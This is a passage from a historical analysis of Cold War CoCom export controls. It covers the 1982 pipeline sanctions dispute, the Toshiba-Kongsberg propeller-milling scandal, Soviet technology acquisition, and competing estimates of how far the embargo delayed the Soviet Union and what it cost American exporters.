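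The controls were meant to preserve lead time, which is how far the follower lags behind the leader. The Defense Science Board accepted that they could not do so indefinitely. If two countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the follower gains from its own work and from whatever spreads from the leader, so the gap narrows even if the leader sells nothing. The leader should then wait to sell until a sale would add little to what the follower can do. A conceptual breakthrough is easier to protect because few people understand it at first. The task force therefore proposed to deny sales of technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, and to consider approving sales when the advance would be only evolutionary. It also admitted that nobody could predict revolutionary advances, which would have made the rule difficult to apply to a new technology.

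The report recommended cutting off critical know-how to any CoCom member that let it reach a communist country, and giving neutral countries only what Washington would be willing to send to communist states directly.

The Bucy Report proposed fewer controls on products in return for tighter ones on know-how. Washington adopted the tighter controls more readily than the looser ones. The Defense Department began compiling a Militarily Critical Technologies List, and Congress made the list a legal requirement in the Export Administration Act of 1979. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the list covered fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, sensors and advanced optics, and the shift towards controlling know-how blurred the line between civilian and military exports, because the same know-how serves both. The Bucy Report also warned that even the spread of ordinary commercial computers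 would give Soviet society the "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology.

The list eventually ran to 800 pages, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, a law-journal comment (Wrubel 1989). Although it was classified, American officials used it to argue for new controls in CoCom, with only partial success. Of the 214 categories on the separate list that the Commerce Department enforced, just 124 matched CoCom's.

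### No exceptions for the Soviet Union

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other CoCom members to stop granting exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviets. This was a large change, because CoCom had approved nearly every request it received in the 1970s. Some trade in listed goods continued. By Wrubel's account, about half the items on the industrial list were less sensitive, and each government could license those itself.

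The United States had been the largest applicant for exceptions, so American companies gave up a good deal of business under the new policy, which probably made the policy easier for the allies to accept. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 study, found that the United States still submitted most of the requests, now mainly for sales to China. In 1985 CoCom agreed to process Chinese cases faster. West German officials had warned in the 1970s that favouring China over the Soviet Union could break up CoCom, but it held together, perhaps because European and Japanese firms also wanted Chinese orders.

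President Reagan, who took office in 1981, wanted to go further. The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed Soviet gains from Western technology in computers, lasers, radars and microelectronics, including complete industrial processes for microelectronics. The administration proposed stricter export controls, more work against industrial espionage, a longer list of critical technologies and less open exchange of university research. At a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, Reagan persuaded the allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. At that meeting, in January 1982, they agreed to review CoCom's whole control list and to make their national controls equally effective. By then the allies were quarrelling with Washington over a gas pipeline.

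### The pipeline dispute

The pipeline would run about 4,500 kilometres from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to the Soviet Union's western border. In the autumn of 1981 European companies signed contracts to supply equipment, and in November the West German company Ruhrgas agreed to buy the gas. Gaz de France followed in January. European banks would lend much of the money for the equipment, and the Soviet Union would repay them from its gas sales.

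The pipeline needed gas turbines to drive the compressors that pushed the gas along it. The European manufacturers built their turbines to an American design and bought the rotors, the spinning core, from General Electric. Only one European company, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had a licence to make the rotors itself.

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and began arresting members of the trade union Solidarity. Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he stopped American exports of equipment for the pipeline. General Electric could no longer ship rotors, and Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines to Komatsu of Japan. The allies criticised martial law but did not cancel their contracts. CoCom did not embargo the equipment, and the European companies could get rotors from Alsthom-Atlantique.

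Western leaders met at Versailles in early June 1982 but did not agree on how far to limit credit to the Soviet Union. On 18 June Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the United States claimed authority over exports if the goods came from the United States, if they contained or used American products or technology, or if an American owned or controlled the exporter. The June order covered Alsthom-Atlantique because it used American technology, and Dresser France, which was building compressors, because it was the subsidiary of a Texas company.

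European governments responded by ordering or urging their firms to deliver, which left the firms to defy either their own government or the United States. Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid the turbine maker John Brown from complying with the American order. France legally required Dresser France to ship its compressors. Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and the European Community protested that the American measures violated international law. When Dresser France shipped the first compressors in August, the United States cut it off from American supplies and soon penalised the other exporters too.

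On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions. He announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods and to coordinate their export credits. The French government said it had not agreed to any of this. Soviet gas reached France through the new line in early 1984.

Western Europe was in recession, and the contracts meant work for steel and engineering companies that had little else to do. The gas would also reduce the region's dependence on oil from the Middle East. Washington feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas instead, since West Germany expected to buy about 30 percent of its gas from the Soviet Union. It also feared that the Soviet Union would spend the earnings on its armed forces. The United States had relatively little trade to lose. Wrubel puts trade with the East at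 1.7 percent of American exports, compared with 2 to 6 percent of the total trade of the larger European countries. Reagan had also ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, to the relief of American farmers, and he did not reimpose it over Poland. Europeans asked why they should give up steel contracts while the Americans went on selling wheat.

General Electric's rotor was the nearest thing to a chokepoint in the project, but withholding it failed because the company had already taught a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, to make it. The task force had warned in 1976 that know-how could not be recalled. Washington could still threaten Alsthom-Atlantique with the loss of future American technology, but the French government could make the company deliver. In the suppliers' game, the American penalty was large enough to hurt individual firms but too small to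 sway governments that wanted the sale, and those governments could impose penalties of their own.

Extraterritorial controls damaged relations among the allies, who called them "technological imperialism", but did not destroy CoCom. The National Academies found that CoCom grew stronger despite the quarrel, and that nobody in the alliance seriously disputed that Soviet purchases of leading dual-use technology were a military threat. The allies were willing to deny the Soviet Union military technology, but they had never agreed to punish it for events in Poland or to stop it from earning money. The MATCH Act, an American bill on chipmaking machines, would revive the quarrel over extraterritorial controls four decades later.

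### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

CoCom's worst known breach involved goods that everyone agreed were embargoed. In late 1979 or early 1980, the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of machines for cutting ships' propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The Soviet side insisted on electronic controls from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. The trading house C. Itoh handled the export.

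A propeller blade is a twisted surface, so the tool that cuts it has to move and tilt in several directions at once. Each independent movement is an axis. CoCom allowed its members to sell the Soviet Union controls that coordinated two axes, but Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 used nine. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian study of the affair, reports that each machine was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

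The buyers ordered four of the machines for $17.4 million in April 1981 and another four, with five axes, for $10.7 million in April 1983, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). By late 1984 the machines had gone to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad.

To get export papers for the first order, Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was selling the TDP 70/110, a two-axis machine that would help improve Leningrad's electricity supply. According to the Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company made this look true by shipping the machines with two-axis controls, for which it could obtain a certificate that no restriction applied, and Kongsberg helped convert the machines in the Soviet Union. Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernard John Green, told the Norwegian trade ministry that his company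 was supplying the permitted two-axis controller. Neither country's customs officers were equipped to check a machine's capabilities, and MITI's officials generally assumed that a large company had filled in its application honestly.

The company also hid the machines' capabilities from its own employees. When Soviet visitors came to inspect the machines, engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the rest after the other employees had left, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarised an inquiry that Toshiba had commissioned. The company disguised the second group of machines as simple equipment for boring holes and spread the income from one shipment over two accounting periods so the jump in sales would not attract attention.

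### Why the firms took the risk

Toshiba Machine had turned to communist customers in 1975, when the oil crisis reduced demand for machine tools elsewhere. According to the Tokyo District Court, these customers were attractive because state planning made orders steady, governments paid reliably, and they needed less service after the sale. A French competitor, Ratier-Forest, had weakened the company's earlier restraint. It apparently took an order that Toshiba Machine had refused in the mid-1970s. Time reported that when the Soviet buyers returned, Toshiba Machine's president told the manager in charge of exports to do whatever it took to win the order.

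The rumoured French sale did take place. Wicken found that between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg supplied programmable controls to the same Leningrad shipyard and to one in Kiev, mostly through Ratier-Forest, whose machines moved in five axes at once. American and British officials believed the embargo covered these machines. France disagreed and had never submitted the sale to CoCom. Its position may have been defensible, because the rules at the time did not clearly mention computerised controls, and the members settled the point only at a meeting in 1976. The legal argument hardly mattered to Toshiba Machine, which had obeyed the rule as it understood it while a competitor was paid for supplying the machines.

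Kongsberg broke the rules more often than Toshiba Machine, though less seriously than the totals suggest. Norwegian police examined 141 control systems it had sold to the Soviet Union from 1974 onwards and concluded that 112 of the sales had broken CoCom's rules. Wicken argues that most of these did little harm. Some predated the clarification of 1976, and many more were of three-axis systems, which governments routinely approved if a company asked. He counts 17 that gave the Soviet Union something it should not have had. Four of them were for Toshiba's nine-axis machines, and ten went with five-axis French machines in 1981–83, so French equipment was still reaching Soviet buyers while Toshiba Machine was filling its order.

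Kongsberg's data division had lost money for years and was in danger of closing. It specialised in controls for complicated machines, which the embargo barred it from selling in the East, and many of its engineers thought the embargo was meant to protect American industry. The division closed in 1985 despite its sales to the Soviet Union.

The likely punishment was too small to deter either firm. After the discovery, the Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which King's College London estimates cost it more than $100 million in sales. The eight machines brought in about $28 million. If the profit margin was the same on all these sales, the deal was worth risking such a ban if the chance of being caught was below about 28 percent. Few managers would have put the chance that high, because nobody opened the crates. The calculation also leaves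 out the parent company, which owned just over half of Toshiba Machine and sold billions of dollars' worth of goods in the United States. The subsidiary's managers wanted the order, and most of the business they were risking was the parent company's.

### Discovery

Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, exposed the sale after the company dismissed him. He reportedly demanded money from Toshiba for his silence and, when he got none, wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the case together from several clues.

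*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer in the agency's internal journal, describes what followed. The United States raised the matter with Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied it. American officials returned in December with better evidence, but Japan rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans presented the case to the other CoCom members in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan did so only after the American press had taken up the story. Japan admitted the violation between May and July. Meanwhile, employees of Toshiba Machine had burned records in the factory's furnaces and agreed on a false report to MITI.

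The delay damaged CoCom's reputation almost as much as the sale did. An allied government had specific intelligence but accepted its own exporter's word for a year, because it could not check independently and had some reason not to investigate.

### How much quieter did the submarines become?

Members of Congress heard that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so its actual size was very uncertain.

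The higher claims are doubtful. Norwegian defence researchers believed that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, with noise halving every three years. At that rate, a reduction to a twentieth takes about 13 years of work on the whole vessel, and one improved part is unlikely to have achieved it alone. The Soviet navy also introduced two of the quieter classes, the Oscar in 1981 and the Kilo in 1982, before Toshiba's first two machines were installed in 1983.

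Wicken collected expert opinion but warned that much of the evidence was secret. The machinery inside a nuclear submarine seems to have made more of the detectable noise than the propeller did. Soviet scientists had probably worked out the right shape for a quiet propeller without help, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American yards still largely did, but this was slow. The Norwegian government concluded that the machines had mainly increased the number of good propellers the Soviet Union could make for its fleet of about 300 submarines. The sale probably did more to reduce the West's advantage in quantity than to shorten the Soviet lag.

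Even the link between particular machines and submarines was uncertain. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, but later decided that those machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers and that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers. The Soviet navy had also learned from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets for 17 years, that the United States could track its submarines by their noise. The American navy secretary, John Lehman, put much of the blame for the quieter submarines on Walker's spy ring, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, blamed the milling machines.

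Some of those making the estimates also stood to benefit from high ones. *The Toshiba Case* reports that many in the Defense Department used the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. Wicken adds that the Pentagon's office for technology security needed a dramatic example because Congress and industry were pressing for looser export controls in early 1987. These motives don't show that the sale was harmless, since a machine that makes precise military parts faster is the kind of keystone equipment that CoCom existed to withhold.

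### Penalties in three countries

In Japan the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, so the court could punish only a later shipment of cutter heads and software in 1984. In March 1988 it fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. The judges held that the men had followed orders and that nobody had proved any harm to international peace and security. The consequences outside court were heavier. Besides the one-year export ban on Toshiba Machine, the government barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months. Toshiba Machine's president resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba.

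Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime in Norway, so prosecutors charged Green with giving the trade ministry false information. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company and its Moscow office.

The US Congress wanted to punish the parent companies. The most severe proposal would have banned Toshiba's products from the United States for up to five years, which Time magazine estimated would cost $2.8 billion a year. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, arguing that it would achieve more by helping Japan and Norway improve their controls. Toshiba said that the parent company had known nothing. In August 1987 the CIA reported strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent had itself sold microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* listed the alleged sales, including a complete chip factory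 to Czechoslovakia in 1979 and a production line to East Germany in 1986. Tokyo denied any wrongdoing.

The trade act of August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but barred their parent companies only from selling to the US government, with exceptions. The anger that led to these sanctions was partly about trade. Wicken shows that sanctions had support from members of Congress who wanted to open the Japanese market as well as members who wanted to close the American one, and the French firms that had sold to the same shipyard received far less attention.

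### Theft, front companies and the Farewell documents

Tekmashimport, which King's College London describes as linked to the KGB, the Soviet security service, was part of a large system for acquiring Western technology. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, collected requests from the ministries for specific Western devices and blueprints. The KGB's Directorate T, which handled scientific and technical intelligence, and the GRU, the military intelligence agency, did much of the work of obtaining them. A second programme, which the foreign trade ministry ran with the intelligence services, diverted Western manufacturing and test equipment into weapons factories.

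The Soviet services often set up a company in the West that ordered a controlled machine for an apparently innocent use and then sent it east through another country. They also used real companies willing to break the rules for a high price, and agents inside foreign firms. Wrubel cites news reports of about 2,000 agents, smugglers and middlemen, and of 30,000 pieces of equipment acquired since the late 1970s. The Soviet Union's Ryad computers copied IBM's, and its Agat personal computer copied the Apple II. The Bucy Report's claim that copying finished products rarely worked was therefore too broad, although Soviet engineers did not learn how to build the next computer by copying an existing one.

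The West learned how the system worked from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave French intelligence, which called him Farewell, about 4,000 documents, including Soviet shopping lists, assessments of the acquisitions' value and the names of officers abroad. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him at the Ottawa summit, where Reagan also asked for a stronger CoCom. Western governments later expelled many of these officers.

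Gus Weiss, a White House official who had sat on the Bucy task force, wrote in the 1990s that the United States had also used the lists to pass flawed designs to Soviet collectors. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary, went further and claimed that doctored software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No documents confirm this story, and a former KGB officer from the region has denied it.

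In the early 1980s the CIA attributed about 75 percent (70 in some versions) of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired from the West to Soviet bloc intelligence services. This is a share of the acquisitions that the CIA had identified and judged important, so it does not measure how much the Soviet Union obtained altogether or how well it used what it obtained. Intelligence officers also collected openly available material, so not all of that share was stolen. The figure is often cited as proof that the embargo failed, but it could equally show that the embargo had closed the legal routes, since a ban that stopped every legal sale would push the share obtained by other means close to 100 percent.

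### Higher fences, fewer goods

The reforms of the 1980s began before the Toshiba scandal and sped up after it. CoCom held further high-level meetings in 1983 and 1985. It admitted Spain, improved its cramped headquarters, began to review its lists continuously and gained a group of military advisers, most of them from defence ministries. Members added robotics, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment to the embargo. They also ended a ten-year argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones from the embargo.

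The National Academies judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" but thought its control list was still far longer than the members could enforce. Their panel also objected to the unanimity rule for removing items, because governments were likely to enforce a control badly once they stopped believing in it.

After 1987, national enforcement improved most in Japan and Norway, the two countries at fault. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three, and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. By the earlier calculation, the Toshiba deal would have been worthwhile under a three-year ban only if the chance of detection was below about 9 percent. Norway, which had six licensing officials, planned to increase that number by half and to extend its time limit for prosecutions from two years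 to ten. In January 1988, senior officials of the member governments met at Versailles and agreed to combine stricter enforcement with a shorter list of controlled goods.

Goods could still reach the Soviet bloc through countries outside CoCom, and the panel called the control of exports to those countries the weakest part of the system. The United States negotiated arrangements with Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and others, and could offer cooperative governments easier access to American technology. Some of these countries agreed to stop the re-export of goods from CoCom members, but they generally would not restrict exports of goods their own companies made, so foreign availability remained a problem.

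## What CoCom did to the Soviet Union and what it cost its members

The controls were meant, in the words of the National Academies, to "prevent or delay" improvements in the Warsaw Pact's military capabilities. CoCom clearly did not prevent these improvements, since the Soviet Union was a dangerous military rival to NATO for four decades. Delay is harder to judge because it requires estimating both how far behind the Soviet Union was and how much of that lag the controls caused. Officials and scholars produced several estimates of the lag but hardly any of how much the controls contributed to it.

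### How far behind the Soviet Union was

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging a policy he had run, and his estimate does not show how much of that lead came from the controls.

The Defense Department later drew on the Farewell documents, a set of leaked KGB papers, to calculate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted stricter enforcement, and the estimate supported its case.

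American intelligence agencies estimated in 1983 that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's. They thought the Soviet Union led the world in a few fields, such as chemical warfare, and trailed by as much as 15 years in some areas of computing. The estimate appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), then secret, gives the estimate with the clearest method. It compares the dates on which American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job.

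| Estimate | Technology | American or Western lead, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 |
| Intelligence agencies, 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 |
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| CIA, 1985 | Memory chips | 3–5 |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |

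These figures are hard to reconcile. The Defense Department put the lead in microelectronics at 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, but in 1978 the official in charge of the controls put the lead in electronics at two to five years. Either the two estimates measured different things or one of them was badly wrong. If the Defense Department's starting figure was too high, the lead narrowed less over the next decade than the department's figures suggest.

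The CIA's figure for microprocessors matches the Defense Department's for the mid-1980s, but the agencies disagreed about the trend. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reported that the Soviet Union had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. Six months earlier, the CIA had expected the American lead in computing to grow slightly for the rest of the decade, because the West and Japan were advancing faster than Soviet industry could follow. In April 1988 the Pentagon was still warning that the Soviet Union was closing the gap in weapons, but it claimed a sizable American advantage in microelectronics and data processing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

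Delivery dates also don't account for quantity. By one market estimate, firms in the non-communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Its analysts thought counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. They also thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, so the shortage fell mainly on civilian industry and Soviet allies in Eastern Europe.

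### Whether the lag would have existed anyway

All these estimates describe a Soviet Union under embargo. A five-year lag is consistent with the embargo having added four years or none. CoCom began work before the computer industry had properly started, so there is no earlier period of free trade in computers to compare with.

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. The CIA gave a long list of reasons for the lag in computers, and export controls were not among them. Factory managers had little incentive to risk missing their production quotas by trying something new. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, so they duplicated it. Design institutes sometimes produced machines that the factories could not build, and officials worried that computers would weaken their control over information. The Department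 of Defense similarly attributed Soviet dependence on Western innovation to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. The department's account is fairly strong evidence, because it had every reason to emphasise the controls instead.

Western companies sold modern plants and equipment to the Soviet chemical industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Philip Hanson, a British economist who wrote a study of Soviet technology imports in 1981, found that the industry remained dependent on imports. This suggests that access was not the main problem, because if it had been, Soviet engineers should have learned from the imports and then built their own. Soviet managers were so reluctant to act on their own judgement that they made British suppliers rewrite the operating manuals. An instruction to open a valve had to specify using both hands and making three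 anticlockwise turns.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, makes a related argument about the Soviet policy of acquiring Western chips and copying them. To copy a chip, engineers had to work out its design, adapt it to Soviet production methods and equip a factory to make it, and by then Western firms had moved on. A country that only copies will always lag by at least the time copying takes, however many chips it steals. The CIA's dates support this, with Soviet copies of Intel, Motorola and AMD processors appearing four to seven years after the originals.

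The Soviet Union sometimes gained little even from buying a complete factory. In the 1970s it bought a Japanese plant in Yerevan, with extensive documentation, to make plated-wire memory, a kind of computer memory that keeps its contents when the power fails and withstands radiation. The suppliers handed it over in December 1976. The plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company also stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, so the Soviet Union had bought a technology that was becoming obsolete. However, American missiles used this type of memory, so even a small output may have had military value.

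### How denial could make absorption harder

Those who credit the embargo can reply that absorbing technology takes reliable suppliers as well as clever managers. A Western factory with a bad batch of metal or a broken tester could order replacements from suppliers in several countries, but a Soviet factory often could not, partly because of CoCom. The embargo covered equipment for making semiconductors, and American licensing rules extended to spare parts, servicing and training.

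The CIA's account of Soviet chipmaking suggests how the embargo could have made it harder for the Soviet Union to absorb technology. A processor on a single chip is cheaper and more reliable than one spread over several, but it is harder to manufacture. Soviet factories lacked the equipment to do it well, so designers relied heavily on processors made of several simpler chips. The factories also made few chips of any kind, which probably slowed their learning, since American manufacturers had found that very large production runs quickly exposed the steps that caused defects. If the embargo kept out some of the equipment the factories lacked, it was partly responsible for poor absorption, and the two are not competing explanations.

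The same goes for copying, which was a poor strategy, but Soviet planners had fewer alternatives because they could not openly buy the newest chip factories and the training to run them. The CIA thought that such factories, or detailed production know-how, would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least for a time, and that this had happened before. The agency held this view even though it knew about the Yerevan plant, which is one case against it.

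This reply is plausible but incomplete. The Soviet Union had chosen to cut itself off from much of the world economy, and its enterprises traded mostly with others in the Warsaw Pact that were just as far behind. Soviet managers also feared innovation for reasons other than the embargo.

The absorption argument is weaker for weapons than for the civilian economy, and CoCom was concerned with weapons. The armed forces got money, equipment and the best scientists first, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes them as reasonably capable of innovation. However, few innovations spread between the military and civilian sectors. Central planning therefore explains the shortage of computers in Soviet offices better than it explains a delay in a high-priority missile project.

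Despite what he had found in chemical plants, Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay that development. His verdict is more persuasive than Mountain's because he had no export-control programme to defend, but he gave it in 1981, before enforcement tightened under Reagan. Lind and Mastanduno, writing with today's controls on China in mind, agree that CoCom plausibly contributed to the Western lead but think that the Soviet Union did more than CoCom to hold itself back.

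### What the Soviet records showed

Some of the best evidence that CoCom had an effect comes from the Soviet side. According to *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*, Soviet technology collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year. Intelligence sources estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally. Both problems would have been much smaller under free trade.

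According to the same records, about 70 percent of the Western items that the Soviet Union sought and obtained were under some form of export control. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser, so there is little sign that the stricter policy had an effect. The National Academies panel concluded that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it. The panel did not know how much slower acquisition had delayed Soviet weapons.

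The Defense Department sponsored the one major attempt to estimate the dollar value of the export controls' benefits. In 1985 a group of military and technical experts reviewed export applications from 1983 and 1984, most of which the government had refused, and picked out 79 that involved important, advanced technology. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more on defence to compensate.

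The panel criticised the experts for not checking whether the Soviet Union could get the items elsewhere or use them, and for assuming that a refused licence meant the technology never arrived. It asked the Pentagon for the underlying data but did not receive it.

The Pentagon's report also contained a much larger figure, $20 billion to $50 billion a year, for the cost of the Soviet acquisition programme. The panel found nothing in the report to support it, but defenders of the controls still used it. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited it as the annual burden on Western defence budgets and argued that America was paying twice, once to develop a technology and again to counter it in Soviet hands.

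The argument about paying twice is sound even if the number is not, because delay is valuable when it lets the leader respond later. The record supports the conclusion that CoCom delayed some Soviet military programmes by an unknown amount, and that the Soviet Union was bad at using the technology that leaked through. A rival with more capable firms would have recovered faster from the same embargo.

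### The estimate of $9.3 billion a year

For the costs, the panel turned to the consultant William Finan. Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put them at $9.3 billion and 188,000 American jobs in 1985:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to non-communist countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
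| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Value of refused licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

Most of the loss was in trade with friendly countries. American companies needed licences for many sales to Western Europe and Japan, because the goods might end up in the Soviet bloc. Foreign buyers often needed American permission to resell the goods, too. A West German customer could avoid these requirements by buying from a West German or Japanese supplier.

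Finan's largest number depends on a single industry, analytic instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted licensing requirements on about half the instrument categories that had needed a licence, and eight months later it reimposed many of them. This gave the panel's analysts a rare chance to measure how the controls affected sales. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, they found that exports rose about 7 percent above their expected level when the controls were lifted and fell 12 percent below it when they were reimposed.

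Finan took 10 percent from this range as the rate of lost sales on individually licensed exports to other CoCom countries. He used a somewhat higher rate for Western countries outside CoCom, where he judged the effect to be greater, and estimated a combined loss of $3.8 billion. He assumed half the rate for exports under bulk licences, which covered many shipments at once, and this added $1.5 billion. He assumed a tenth of the rate for related exports that needed no prior approval, which added $0.6 billion. The lower rates were his judgement after surveys and interviews with companies. The $5.9 billion total therefore rests on what happened to one kind of product over about 18 months.

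The estimate for communist countries is rougher still. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods in 1985, while the United States sold well under $1 billion. Roughly 90 percent of that trade needed no individual licence, and Finan assumed that American firms could have won a tenth of this portion, half their usual share of world trade in manufactures. He then added the two kinds of lost sales and multiplied by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars to estimate the number of jobs lost.

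Finan's $9.3 billion estimate compares the existing system with one in which every CoCom country ran the same controls, not with one that had no embargo. Most of it is therefore the cost of the United States being stricter and slower than its allies. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported it as the cost of trying to keep high technology from the Soviet bloc, which is a much broader claim.

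It is also a cost to the United States, not to the coalition as a whole. In estimating trade with the bloc, Finan assumed that other Western suppliers made every sale the Americans lost. If the same was broadly true elsewhere, much of the money moved from American firms to German, French and Japanese ones.

### Critics of the estimate

The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reports that Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary whose office oversaw export controls, denounced the study and suggested that its authors cared more about business profits than national security. Perle was defending his own office's policy. The panel that wrote the study included technology executives, among them the chairman of a laser manufacturer, but it also included a former defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA. Its chairman, Lew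 Allen, had run the National Security Agency and been the Air Force's chief of staff.

Other critics thought Finan's figure was too low. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from the trade-policy institute IATP, argued that the cumulative cost was far higher. Finan agreed that he had probably underestimated it. He had left out, among other things, small firms that never tried to export, the long-term loss of customers' trust, and sales by foreign companies that used American parts.

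The estimate may also be too high. The table adds lost profits and research budgets to lost sales, which counts some money twice because part of those profits and budgets would have come from the sales. Not all the affected workers and factories would have stood idle. The Congressional Research Service (2000) warned that lost sales alone are probably an inaccurate measure of the burden, because controls have other economic effects, some of them positive. The National Academies presented the estimate as a guide to the scale of the problem and said that none of the panel's recommendations depended on it.

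Finan estimated that 94 percent of American trade under licence was in goods below the highest level of military importance. Foreign competitors could supply these goods most easily, so controls on them cost American firms the most sales and denied the Soviet Union the least. Controls on the most sensitive goods cost fewer sales and denied it more, because buyers had few alternatives to American suppliers. The Defense Department's experts had likewise found important technology in only a small fraction of the cases. A shorter list of controlled goods could have avoided much of the cost and still delayed the Soviet Union almost as much.

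### Slow licences and lost customers

The Commerce Department reported that an individual licence took 27 days on average in early 1986. Exporters put the average at 54 days, partly because they counted from the day they posted the application. Japan's trade ministry usually answered within two or three days if the goods were going to a non-communist country. It also discussed sales with companies while they were still negotiating, so a Japanese exporter could tell a customer early whether the deal would go through.

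About 5 percent of American cases took much longer than the average, at more than 100 days. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer, an instrument for chemical analysis, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. While it waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to the bloc. The spectrometer needed a licence because of the disk drives and processors it contained, although it was not itself on the American control list. Factories in several countries were making components of that kind by the million.

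When small companies applied to sell to non-communist countries, the government took 25 percent longer to decide than it did for large companies and was two and a half times as likely to refuse.

Of the 170 companies that answered the panel's survey, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the past year mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent said existing customers had told them they would prefer a supplier outside the United States. Firms that want looser rules may exaggerate the harm, and customers seldom give a single reason for going elsewhere. But the survey results are consistent with the evidence from instrument sales, which came from trade statistics rather than complaints.

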